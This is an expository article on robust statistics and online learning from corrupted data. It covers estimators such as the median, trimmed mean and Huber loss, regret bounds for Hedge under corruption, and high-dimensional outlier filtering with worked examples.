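# Robust Statistics and Online Learning from Corrupted Data

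## What do data corruption, robust estimation and regret mean?

Robust statistics estimates properties of the sound data in a dataset, such as its mean or trend, when some of the data is wrong. The errors may come from a failed sensor, a misplaced decimal point, or false records planted by someone with a stake in the result. John Tukey, Peter Huber and others founded the field around 1960. Online learning is a branch of machine learning that works without a finished dataset. An algorithm makes a prediction or choice, receives feedback on how well it did, and may repeat this for millions of rounds. The central measure in online learning is regret, which Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces to work on games and statistical decisions in the 1950s.

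The two fields overlap when false data arrives in a stream. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of click fraud. A website learns from clicks which advertisement to show. Bots run searches that trigger one advertisement but never click on it, so the website's algorithm rates it poorly and shows a competitor's instead.

### Estimating one number from partly false readings

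Suppose a statistician takes 100 readings of a quantity whose true value is near 0, and someone replaces five of them with 1,000. The mean jumps to about 50, because the five false readings add 5,000 to the sum, which is divided by 100. Larger false values would raise the mean without limit, and Vepakomma notes in *Robustness in train and test time* that a single bad point is enough to do this.

The median, the middle value in sorted order, hardly moves. In the worst case, the five replaced readings all came from the low end, and the median moves up five places in the original order. If the uncorrupted readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this shifts the median by about 0.13, whether the false readings are 1,000 or a billion.

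The contamination rate, ε, is the share of data that is corrupted, here 0.05. The median tolerates any ε below one half. No method can do better in general, because if half the points come from one distribution and half from another, there is no way to tell from the data which half is uncorrupted (Bahng and Zhang, 2026, *Robust Statistics*). The breakdown point is the contamination rate at which useful guarantees stop.

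Below the breakdown point, some error remains however much data comes in. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. If the means of two bell curves differ by an amount proportional to ε, an adversary can add different false points to each curve so that the two mixtures are identical. Unlimited data would then determine the mixture exactly, but not which mean is the true one. The median's error for bell-curve data is also proportional to ε, so no estimator can improve on it in this case by more than a constant factor.

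The median is also a poor estimate of the mean when the data are lopsided, as incomes are, because the two differ even without corruption. The trimmed mean avoids most of this problem. It discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping the top five and bottom five of the 100 readings, for example, removes every reading of 1,000. Trimming enough requires knowing roughly how much corruption to expect. Diakonikolas and Kane give the trimmed mean's error as proportional to σε√log(1/ε) when the tails of the data are as thin as a bell curve's, where σ measures the spread, and to σ√ε when only the variance is bounded. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, these are about 0.09 and 0.22. The error is larger under the weaker assumption because honest data may then contain rare large values, and the adversary's points can look like those.

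Rare large values can distort the mean even when nobody has tampered with the data, and median-of-means reduces this distortion. As *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) describes it, the method divides the data into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. An extreme value then spoils only its own group's average. Lugosi and Mendelson survey this family of estimators in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019). The method also withstands a little deliberate corruption, provided fewer than half the groups are spoiled. The five false readings can spoil at most five groups. That is a quarter of the groups if there are 20 groups of five, but half if there are ten groups of ten, in which case the estimate may again be near 50.

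Huber's own device works through the penalty for error. The mean is the number that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. The Huber loss joins the two at a threshold δ. For an error r it equals

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise.

Under squared loss, a reading pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, so a reading of 1,000 pulls with a force of 1,000. Under the Huber loss, the pull stops growing at δ. With δ = 1 and honest readings from the same bell curve as before, the five false readings pull upwards with a total force of 5. About a third of the honest readings also lie beyond the threshold, where their pull is fixed. The other honest readings pull back harder as the estimate rises, and they balance the false ones once it reaches about 0.08. In regression, where the task is to predict a response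 from an input, the pull is the capped error multiplied by the input, so the Huber loss limits the effect of an extreme response but not of an extreme input.

These tools handle one number at a time, and estimating many coordinates together is a much harder problem.

### Learning round by round

Orabona introduces online learning with a guessing game. In each of T rounds an adversary picks a number yₜ between 0 and 1 and hides it, the learner guesses xₜ, and the adversary then reveals yₜ. The learner pays (xₜ − yₜ)². Nobody assumes that the numbers follow a pattern or a probability distribution, so a low total loss is too much to ask. The learner aims for a low regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

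Regret = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − min over u of Σ ℓₜ(u),

where ℓₜ is the loss function of round t. A learner is no-regret if this quantity grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero.

In the guessing game, the learner can do well by guessing the average of all past numbers. Orabona proves that the regret of this strategy is at most 4 + 4 ln T, or about 32 after 1,000 rounds, whatever the adversary does. But the proof relies on every number lying between 0 and 1. Without that limit, one extreme number would pull the guesses far off, just as it did with the 100 readings.

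Playing whatever was best so far fails in other games. If the losses are linear and keep changing sign, the learner jumps from one end of its range to the other and is wrong nearly every time, with regret close to T. Online gradient descent moves more cautiously. After each round it takes a small step against the slope of the latest loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − η gₜ),

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at xₜ, η is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has left the allowed set. The regret bound follows from watching the squared distance between xₜ and any fixed comparator u. For convex losses, a round in which the learner does worse than u by some amount shrinks that squared distance by at least 2η times the amount, apart from an error of at most η²L², where L is the largest possible gradient. The distance starts no larger than the diameter D of the allowed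 set and cannot fall below zero. Adding up all rounds gives a regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2, and the choice η = D/(L√T) turns this into DL√T. A hundred times as many rounds means ten times the regret, and a tenth of the regret per round.

When the choice is among N separate options, usually called experts, the standard method is multiplicative weights, which also goes by the name Hedge. The learner sees every expert's loss after each round, and in round t it gives expert i the probability

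pₜ(i) ∝ exp(−ηₜ Lₜ₋₁(i)),

where Lₜ₋₁(i) is the expert's total loss over all earlier rounds and ηₜ is the step size for round t. The exponential is the expert's weight, and the learner rescales the weights so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a fixed step size η, this amounts to multiplying an expert's weight by exp(−ηℓ) after each loss ℓ. With a changing step size the two rules give different algorithms, and the guarantee that follows belongs to the rule with total losses. For losses between 0 and 1 and ηₜ = √(8 ln N / t), the regret is at most √(2T ln N) + (ln N)/8, a classical bound that Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, restates. The number of experts enters only through its logarithm.

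A two-round example with three experts, A, B and C, shows the mechanism. Setting η = ln 2 means that a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. All weights start at 1, so each expert's initial probability is 1/3.

- In round 1 the losses are 0 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. The learner's expected loss is 2/3. The weights become 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.
- In round 2 the losses are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The learner's expected loss is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The weights become 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and the probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5.

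The learner has lost 17/12 in total, A and B have each lost 1, and the regret is 5/12, or about 0.42.

### What the adversary may do

To define a data corruption problem, we have to specify how much of the data is corrupt (five per cent, for example), who picked the corrupt data, and what they knew when they picked it. The table sets out five models.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What it may change | What has a limit |
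|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The true distribution and the algorithm, but not the data drawn | The points that chance selects, to any value | The probability ε that chance selects a given point |
| Strong contamination | The whole dataset and the algorithm | Any points it likes, to any value | The fraction ε of points changed |
| Corruption budget | The true losses up to and including this round, and the learner's past choices | The losses of any actions in any round, within the normal range | The largest change in each round, added up over all rounds: at most C |
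| k corrupted rounds | Everything so far, including the learner's current prediction | The entire loss in rounds it picks, by any amount | The number of rounds, k |
| Dishonest sources | At worst, all past reports and the algorithm | Every report from the sources it controls | The number or fraction of sources it controls |

In the Huber model, the number of bad points is random. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that only its expected value, ε times the sample size, is fixed. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) stresses that the strong adversary can also choose which good points to remove. With the 100 readings, it would delete the five lowest and move the median five places. Random deletion removes high and low readings about equally, so the median moves about half as far.

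Some models combine random and adversarial corruption. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) extends Huber's model to online regression. Rounds are corrupted at random, and in each corrupted round an adversary who knows the whole history chooses what the learner sees.

The corruption budget comes from Lykouris and colleagues. It has no counterpart among the older statistical models because it measures the total size of the changes rather than their number. An adversary with a budget of 50 can completely reverse the losses in 50 rounds or change the loss in 5,000 rounds by 0.01 each. When losses lie between 0 and 1, corrupting k rounds uses a budget C of at most k, but if corrupted losses can be any size, no finite budget covers every way of corrupting k rounds.

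Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. Bahng and Zhang use "Huber contamination" for what most authors call the strong model, and *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) uses C for a number of rounds. "Robust" also has a second meaning. In Ashkezari (2026), *Robust Online Learning*, the adversary perturbs the input when the learner makes a prediction, then reveals the clean input and its true label. In all five models above, the adversary instead falsifies the data the learner learns from.

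*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of noise in classification that differ mainly in who picks the bad examples. Under malicious noise, a close relative of Huber contamination, the adversary gains control of each training example independently with probability ε. Under nasty noise, the classification version of strong contamination, the adversary reads the whole training set first and then chooses which examples to corrupt, about the same number in total.

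If the learner must work for every distribution of inputs, the difference between malicious and nasty noise nearly vanishes. Given any efficient algorithm with error a under malicious noise at rate ε, Blanc and colleagues construct one with error of about a(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise at the same rate. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, say 1,000, there is a classification problem that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate ε, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate ε/r. This second result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

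The gap arises when computing time is limited. With unlimited time, a brute-force search reaches an error proportional to ε under either kind of noise. The gap comes partly from contradictory examples, in which the same input appears with both labels. Under malicious noise, at least one example in such a pair must come from the adversary, and an algorithm can use that information. Blanc and colleagues show that for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap in tolerable noise rates shrinks to a factor of two. The models are often interchangeable, but a guarantee proved for one does not automatically hold for another.

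### Whose losses count?

The √T bounds hold for every sequence of losses in the permitted range, including one chosen by an adversary. They don't solve the problem of corruption, because they apply to regret computed from the losses reported to the learner, and those reports may be false.

Suppose the round 2 report in the three-expert example was falsified, and A actually lost 0 and B lost 1. The regret on the reported losses is still 0.42. On the true losses, the learner lost 2/3 in round 1 and 1/2 in round 2 while A lost nothing, so the regret is 7/6, or about 1.17. The learner also enters round 3 giving A and B equal probability, whereas accurate reports would have led it to give A probability 2/3 and B 1/6.

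Clean regret is the regret over all rounds, computed with the true losses. In the example, it is 1.17. Robust regret is the regret summed over only the uncorrupted rounds. Only round 1 is uncorrupted in the example, so the robust regret is 2/3.

The corruption budget C limits how far clean regret can differ from reported regret. If the false report in some round shifts no loss by more than c, it shifts the learner's loss and the comparator's loss by at most c each. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two regrets therefore differ by at most 2C over the whole run. Without modification, multiplicative weights thus has a clean regret of at most √(2T ln N) + (ln N)/8 + 2C. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the first two terms come to about 215. If the adversary falsifies 5% of the rounds completely, C is 500 and the last term adds 1,000.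 A small, fixed budget adds little regret, but if a fixed fraction of rounds is bad, C grows in step with T and the bound no longer implies no-regret.

Amir and colleagues get a better result when the true losses are random draws from a fixed distribution and the best expert leads the runner-up by an average margin Δ. Clean regret is then of order (ln N)/Δ + C, which doesn't depend on T. The proof is short if the learner knows Δ. The standard analysis with step size η bounds the reported regret by (ln N)/η plus η times a sum of squared loss differences between each expert and the best one, weighted by the learner's probabilities. Each squared difference is at most 1, and following an inferior expert adds at least Δ to the clean regret on average, so the sum is at most the clean regret divided by Δ. Setting η = Δ/2 makes the second term at most half the clean regret. Subtracting that half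 from both sides and accounting for false reports, which add at most 2C, bounds the clean regret by 4(ln N)/Δ + 4C. A learner who knows neither Δ nor C can get the same order of regret by shrinking the step size over time.

The term C is unavoidable. Suppose that one of two experts always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, but the adversary reports 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner cannot tell which expert is better in those rounds, so it loses about C/2.

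Yet Ito proves a regret bound of order (ln N)/Δ + √(C (ln N)/Δ) for the same algorithm, which grows much more slowly in C because Ito counts the reported losses, while Amir and colleagues count the true ones. With ten experts, Δ = 0.1 and C = 500, the corruption term is about 107 in Ito's bound and 500 in theirs, ignoring constants, which are large in Ito's bound. Ito sensibly argues that the corrupted losses should count when the corruption changes the experts' predictions themselves, because the learner then suffers those losses, and that the true losses should count when it changes only what the learner observes. Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted rewards, which is a little odd for click fraud, since a website presumably cares about its real customers. Amir and colleagues use a similar advertising example and count the true losses for that reason. Chen and colleagues also aim for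 low clean regret in regression under Huber contamination, where no algorithm can remove a part of the regret that grows with T.

Robust regret suits corruption of unlimited size. van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, after observing that the usual guarantees depend heavily on bounded losses. A single enormous gradient makes L enormous, and with it the bound DL√T. Algorithms that adapt to the gradients they receive do no better, because one huge gradient shrinks their steps in every later round and they almost stop learning. Robust regret leaves the outlier rounds out of the sum, and the goal is a bound that depends only on the gradients in the remaining rounds, even though the learner never finds out which rounds those are. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) similarly counts only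 rounds with legitimate feedback when a learner infers an expert's goals from the expert's choices.

Clean regret requires that every corrupted loss has replaced a true one, as when a bot hides what real customers would have clicked. When a sensor glitches, there may be no true loss to recover, and then, of the two measures, only robust regret makes sense. However, robust regret does not count the learner's predictions in the corrupted rounds, however bad they are.

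## How can corrupted points be found in high-dimensional data?

A data point may have thousands of coordinates, such as one for each pixel of an image. The simplest way to extend the median to such data is to take the median of each coordinate separately, and Diakonikolas and Kane explain why this fails. An adversary who controls a fraction ε of bell-curve data can shift the median of every coordinate by an amount proportional to ε. By Pythagoras's theorem, d shifts of size ε add up to a total error of ε√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01 this is about 1, where the unit is the standard deviation of a single coordinate. Efficient algorithms now achieve an error of about ε√log(1/ε), which is 0.02 for the same ε and does not depend on d. (Both figures leave out constant factors.)

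Discarding the points furthest from the centre doesn't reliably remove the corrupted ones. In 10,000 dimensions, an uncorrupted point is typically √10,000 = 100 from the mean, because it deviates a little in every coordinate. If an adversary places 1% of the points at distance 100, all in the same direction, none of them is unusually far away, but together they move the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1. The same attack also works against the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

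Along any fixed direction the honest points have a standard deviation of only 1, so the false points stand out by 100 standard deviations along the direction the adversary chose, but that direction is hard to find. The Tukey median, an early robust estimator, considers every direction and has an error proportional to ε in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard in general. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another accurate estimator, which makes one-dimensional estimates along a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust regression methods of the time seemed unable to handle a table of even 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

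In 2016 two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm grew with the dimension d only by a factor of √log d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dependence on dimension completely. One of their two algorithms was the filter.

### Stability

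The filter works when the clean data are stable, meaning that every large subset has nearly the same mean and covariance. Take clean points with true mean μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane call a set S of such points (ε, δ)-stable if, for every subset S′ containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of S and every direction v (a vector of length 1),

- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value, and
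- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ differs from 1 by at most δ²/ε.

The definition covers subsets because a strong adversary can delete honest points and the filter will remove some too. The value of δ depends on the tails of the data. The subset that shifts the mean furthest along v leaves out the most extreme ε fraction of points on one side. If the data are subgaussian, meaning their tails are as thin as a bell curve's, this moves the mean by about ε√log(1/ε). If the data have only bounded variance, removing those points can move the mean much further, and δ is about √ε.

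Stability lets us check an estimate without knowing which points are false. Suppose a fraction ε of the points moves the mean by s along some direction. Those points must lie an average of s/ε away from the rest, so they add at least about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the attack above, s is 1 and ε is 0.01, so the variance rises from 1 to about 100. So if no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the false points cannot have moved the mean far. Diakonikolas and Kane bound the error by a constant times δ + √(ελ). The δ term is needed because the adversary may have deleted honest points, which can lower the variance of those that remain and let the false points add a little more without pushing the total above 1 + λ.

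### The filter, step by step

The direction with the largest variance is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and a computer can approximate it quickly without checking directions one by one. This is how the filter avoids the exponential search. In the version that lowers weights instead of deleting points, every point starts with weight wᵢ = 1/n, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the weighted mean μ(w) and the weighted covariance matrix M(w) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − μ(w))(xᵢ − μ(w))ᵀ / Σ wᵢ.
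2. Find the largest eigenvalue of M(w), which is the largest variance in any direction, and its eigenvector v.
3. If that variance is below a threshold, stop and return μ(w).
4. Otherwise give each point the score τᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − μ(w)))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Multiply each weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the largest score, and return to step 1.

Honest points lose weight too, but the corrupted points together lose at least as much. The weight a point loses is proportional to wᵢτᵢ, and as long as the weights still add up to nearly 1, these products add up to roughly the variance V along v. If the honest points have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their part of the sum is at most about 1 + s², where s is the distance between the current mean and the honest mean. By the argument above, s² is of order εV. Once ε is small and V is well above 2 (Diakonikolas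 and colleagues use a threshold of 9), the corrupted points must therefore account for more than half of the sum. Since the corrupted points start with a total weight of ε, the honest points cannot lose more than ε over the whole run. The procedure must end because the weight of the highest-scoring point drops to zero in each pass.

For subgaussian data, a threshold of 9 would be too high to reach the better error rate. The filter has to start removing points when the variance is only slightly above 1, and then most of the sum of scores comes from honest points. Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by setting all but the εn largest scores to zero. Stability limits how much the most extreme honest points can contribute to the remaining sum, so the corrupted points again account for at least half of it. This version requires the honest variance to be 1, or at least known, in every direction, so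 that the algorithm can detect a small excess.

The table gives the resulting error rates, leaving out constants and, in the last column, logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | Error | Error at ε = 0.01 | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.10 | d/ε |
| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | d/ε^(3/2) |
| Variance 1 in every direction, subgaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | d/ε² |

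The error doesn't grow with the dimension, but the amount of data needed does. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the last row gives a requirement of around 100 million points. Even with clean data, the ordinary mean needs about as many to get within 0.01 of the true mean, so the filter isn't the reason the number is so large.

An example from Bahng and Zhang shows that √ε is the best possible rate when only the variance is bounded. It compares a distribution that always gives 0 with one that gives 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second has variance below 1 and mean √ε. An adversary who can change a fraction ε of the data can make the two look the same. For bell-curve data, slow methods such as the Tukey median reach an error of order ε. Under strong contamination, lower bounds suggest that fast methods cannot avoid an extra factor of √log(1/ε). These bounds apply to statistical query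 algorithms, a broad class that uses the data only through estimated averages.

### A two-dimensional example

An example dataset has 18 honest points, with one each at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and 14 at the origin. Their mean is (0, 0) and their variance is 1 in every direction. The adversary adds two points at (3, 3), so the corrupted fraction of the data is ε = 0.1. Checking each coordinate separately would not expose them, since an honest point also has the value 3 in each coordinate.

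The mean of all 20 points is (0.3, 0.3), and the largest variance is 2.52, along the diagonal. With a threshold of 2, the filter continues. The scores along the diagonal are:

| Points | Number | Score | Weight kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), false | 2 | 14.58 | 0% |
| (−3, 0) and (0, −3) | 2 | 6.48 | 56% |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 2 | 2.88 | 80% |
| (0, 0) | 14 | 0.18 | 99% |

The false points lose all their weight, 0.1 of the total, and the honest points lose 0.073. The new mean is about (0.045, 0.045), and no direction has a variance above 0.74, so the filter stops. The error has fallen from 0.42 to 0.06. Some error remains because the false points had pulled the mean towards them, so the honest points on the opposite side scored higher than those on the near side.

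### The filter as an online learner

The filter multiplies each point's weight by a factor that depends on the point's score, much as the multiplicative weights algorithm does with losses. Hopkins, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization*, use this similarity to prove that the filter works. Earlier proofs tracked the filter's progress with a specially constructed quantity, whereas theirs uses a standard regret bound from online learning.

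Each data point is treated as an expert, and its loss in a round is its score. The comparator is the weighting that divides the weight equally among the clean points. Nobody knows which points are clean, but a regret bound holds against every comparator, including this one. The algorithm itself, rather than an outside adversary, computes the losses each round from the direction in which the current weights do worst.

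The algorithm uses a gentler update than the filter above, multiplying wᵢ by 1 − τᵢ/(2ρ), where ρ is an upper bound on all the scores. Unlike the filter, it also moves the weights after each update to the nearest weighting in which they sum to 1 and no weight exceeds 1/((1 − ε)n). This cap prevents the algorithm from making the variance small by putting all the weight on one point.

Write Vₜ for the largest variance in round t. The learner's loss in that round is the weighted average of the scores, which is exactly Vₜ. With a step size of 1/2, the regret bound gives

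average of Vₜ ≤ (3/2) × (average loss of the comparator) + 2ρK/T,

where T is the number of rounds and K measures how far the comparator is from the equal weights at the start. Against a single best expert K would be ln n. Here the comparator covers nearly all the points, so K = ln(1/(1 − ε)), or about ε.

The comparator's loss is also small. Let λ be the largest variance of the clean points in any direction. In round t the comparator loses at most λ + sₜ², where sₜ is the distance between the learner's mean and the clean mean. The learner and the comparator agree on most of the weight, which limits this distance:

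sₜ ≤ √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) × (√λ + √Vₜ).

For ε up to 0.1, this makes sₜ² at most (λ + Vₜ)/4. Writing V for the average of Vₜ and substituting,

V ≤ (3/2)(5λ/4 + V/4) + 2ρK/T.

Moving the terms with V to the left gives (5/8)V ≤ (15/8)λ + 2ρK/T. After T = 4ερ/λ rounds, the last term is below 0.53λ, so V is less than 4λ. At least one round has a Vₜ no larger than the average, and the algorithm returns the mean from the round with the smallest Vₜ. By the bound on sₜ, that mean is within about 3.4√(ελ) of the clean mean, which is the √ε rate from the table.

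These constants assume an exact eigenvector. Hopkins and colleagues allow an approximate one, try less hard to keep the constants small, and prove a bound of 60λ instead of 4λ. They also start by removing the most extreme points, which reduces ρ to about dλ/ε and the number of rounds to about d. Each round takes time proportional to nd, so the total is about nd².

The same approach works for gradient descent, which adds and subtracts weight instead of multiplying it. Hopkins and colleagues show that about nd² iterations are enough, whereas an earlier analysis by Cheng and others needed about n²d⁴. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt published a regret-based analysis of the filter at about the same time. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) runs a filter over many rounds of data.

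### Corrupted data and heavy tails

The filter also helps with heavy-tailed data, where the extreme values are genuine samples. The only assumption is that the covariance is finite, and the estimate must be accurate with high probability 1 − p. In one dimension, median-of-means achieves this by taking the median of group averages, but it was unclear what should replace the median in many dimensions.

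Lugosi and Mendelson found a suitable replacement, but not a fast way to compute it. They showed that if the groups are formed properly, then with probability 1 − p, in each direction at least 99% of the group averages lie close to the true mean, though the exceptions may differ from one direction to another. Hopkins and colleagues call a point with this kind of property a combinatorial centre. Checking whether a point is a combinatorial centre seems to require going through all the directions.

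The filter finds a spectral centre, a point for which a single capped weighting makes the spread around it small in all directions at once. The duality theorem of Hopkins and colleagues shows that spectral centres are equivalent, up to constant factors, to centres that allow different exceptions in each direction, even though requiring one weighting for all directions sounds much more demanding.

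One half of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose that along some direction 40% of the points lie further than 10√λ from the proposed centre. A weighting that can ignore at most 30% of the points must keep at least 10% of them from this distant group. Each of these has a squared distance of at least 100λ, so the weighted spread is well above λ, and the proposed centre is not a spectral centre at level λ.

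The other half uses a minimax theorem. In a two-player game, one player picks the weights to make the spread small and the other picks a mixture of directions to make it large. By the theorem, the value of the game is the same whichever player chooses first. So if no single weighting keeps the spread small in all directions, some mixture of directions makes it large for every weighting. Under that mixture, more than 10% of the points have large scores. Hopkins and colleagues then draw a random direction from the mixture and show that, with positive probability, at least 1% of the points are far from the candidate centre along it. For suitably chosen constants, the candidate is therefore not a combinatorial centre either.

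To estimate a heavy-tailed mean, one can thus run the filter on the group averages. Groups spoiled by extreme values take the place of corrupted points. The resulting error is, up to a constant, the best possible:

√(tr Σ / n) + √(‖Σ‖ log(1/p) / n),

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. The constants in the proof are far too large for direct use. It takes 800 log(1/p) groups, or about 3,700 for p = 0.01, and the error bound for the group averages has a factor of 3,000. Hopkins and colleagues made no attempt to reduce them.

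Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020) reached a similar result at about the same time in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*. They took a different approach, based on the fact that the filter's guarantee holds even if only a large subset of the honest data is stable.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, treat corruption and heavy tails together. They assume that the clean data have a bounded q-th moment for some q ≥ 2 and that an adversary corrupts any fraction ε of the points. For four reweighting methods, including Hedge and a form of gradient descent, they prove that the error has the two terms above plus one of order ε^(1−1/q) for the corruption. None of these methods requires q as an input, and each computes one top eigenvector per step.

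Hedge usually has a large advantage over gradient descent when there are many experts. Oliveira and colleagues find that this advantage disappears here because of the cap on the weights. They also introduce a method that measures the distance between two weightings mainly by how far apart their means are. Halving the part of the error that comes from stopping early takes four times as many steps with this method and 16 times as many with Hedge. But the new method has to solve a harder problem at each step and requires knowing the largest variance.

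Their result also has two limits. First, if the covariance is unknown and differs between directions, the error includes an extra term of order √(ε‖Σ‖), no matter how thin the tails are. Lower bounds again suggest that no fast statistical query algorithm can avoid this term unless the number of data points grows like d². Second, the methods must trim slightly more than a fraction ε of the weight, and the proof requires the trimmed fraction to be below one third. In numerical experiments, Oliveira and colleagues saw all four methods break down at this threshold, but Hopkins and colleagues give a variant of the filter that works up to a contamination rate of one half. Beyond one half, an algorithm can at best return a short list of candidate means.

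### Scoring many directions at once

An adversary can slow the filter down by spreading the false points over many perpendicular directions. The filter deals with the directions one at a time, so it may need d passes. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, replace the single top direction with a weighted mixture of directions. For a covariance matrix M and a number α ≥ 0, they compute

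U = exp(αM) / tr exp(αM), and the score τᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)ᵀ U (xᵢ − μ),

where exp is the matrix exponential and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In effect, each eigenvector of M receives a weight proportional to the exponential of α times its variance, and a point's score is the weighted average of its squared distances along all these directions.

At α = 0 all directions count equally, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the filter's, which uses only the top direction. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divide the variances by the largest one and set α = 4. If three directions have variances 5, 4 and 1, these settings give them weights of about 67%, 30% and 3%. The filter would not use the second direction on its first pass, although false points probably caused its excess variance too.

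The method takes its name from quantum physics but doesn't use a quantum computer. U is the matrix that best balances high average variance with high quantum entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread over the directions.

The exponential weighting is Hedge again, but with directions as the experts and variance as the gain. The full algorithm uses the sum of the covariance matrices from earlier rounds in the exponent, as Hedge uses total past losses. This method is called matrix multiplicative weights, and its regret bound explains the speed. Let V₀ be the largest variance at the start. In each round the algorithm lowers the weights of high-scoring points until the variance averaged over the current mixture is at most V₀/3. The regret bound then limits the largest variance in any direction after T rounds to

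(2/3 + (log d)/T) × V₀.

With T = 20 log d, this is less than three quarters of V₀. The algorithm repeats the procedure until the variance falls to a constant, which takes on the order of (log d)² rounds in total under the usual conditions.

Computing the full matrix exponential would cancel the time saved, so Dong and colleagues approximate the scores with random projections and a short power series. The total running time is then proportional to nd, apart from logarithmic factors. This is close to the best possible, because reading the data already takes time proportional to nd.

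### Early experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues first published their tests of the filter in 2017. They generated up to 400,000 points of bell-curve data in 100 to 400 dimensions and replaced 10% with noise. They compared the filter with the ordinary mean, simple pruning, the geometric median, RANSAC (a method based on random subsamples), and the algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala. Their benchmark was the mean of the uncorrupted points. The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark's at every dimension. The algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala did somewhat worse, and the errors of the other methods grew with the dimension.

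A second test estimated covariances in 10 to 100 dimensions with 5% noise. In high dimensions, the filter's error was about 0.0001 above the benchmark's, while the error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's algorithm was between 0.1 and 2 above it. The noise came from a handful of distributions that the researchers chose, so these tests do not show how the filter would perform against noise designed to defeat it.

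A direct implementation of the 2016 filter algorithm often removed no outliers because its thresholds were so conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues added a search that adjusts the threshold until a pass removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the points, so the user needs a reasonable guess at ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on real data from the genomes of about 1,400 Europeans. A well-known study had shown that plotting such data along its two main directions of variation roughly reproduces the map of Europe. They took a 20-dimensional version of the data and added false points, which ruined the map. The filter largely restored it, while simple pruning did not. But the filter also removed some genuine data points, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and they looked like outliers in a mostly Western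 European sample. This is a serious drawback wherever small groups matter, because the filter can't distinguish a small group of genuine points from a group of false ones.

Dong and colleagues tested their scores as a way to detect outliers, using three kinds of data:

- synthetic points in 128 dimensions, with 20% outliers spread over several directions;
- numerical representations of about 1,000 words from a Sherlock Holmes text, mixed with words from Wikipedia articles;
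- about 4,500 small photographs, mixed with about 500 in which one pixel had been set to a fixed value.

They measured how often a random outlier scored higher than a random honest point. On all three kinds of data, and for a wide range of α, quantum entropy scoring beat both distance from the mean and the top direction alone by at least one standard deviation over 20 trials. On the synthetic data, its lead over the top direction grew as the outliers occupied more directions, and methods based on distances to neighbouring points did poorly. The comparisons with those methods and with two other standard outlier detection methods used only three or four trials each.

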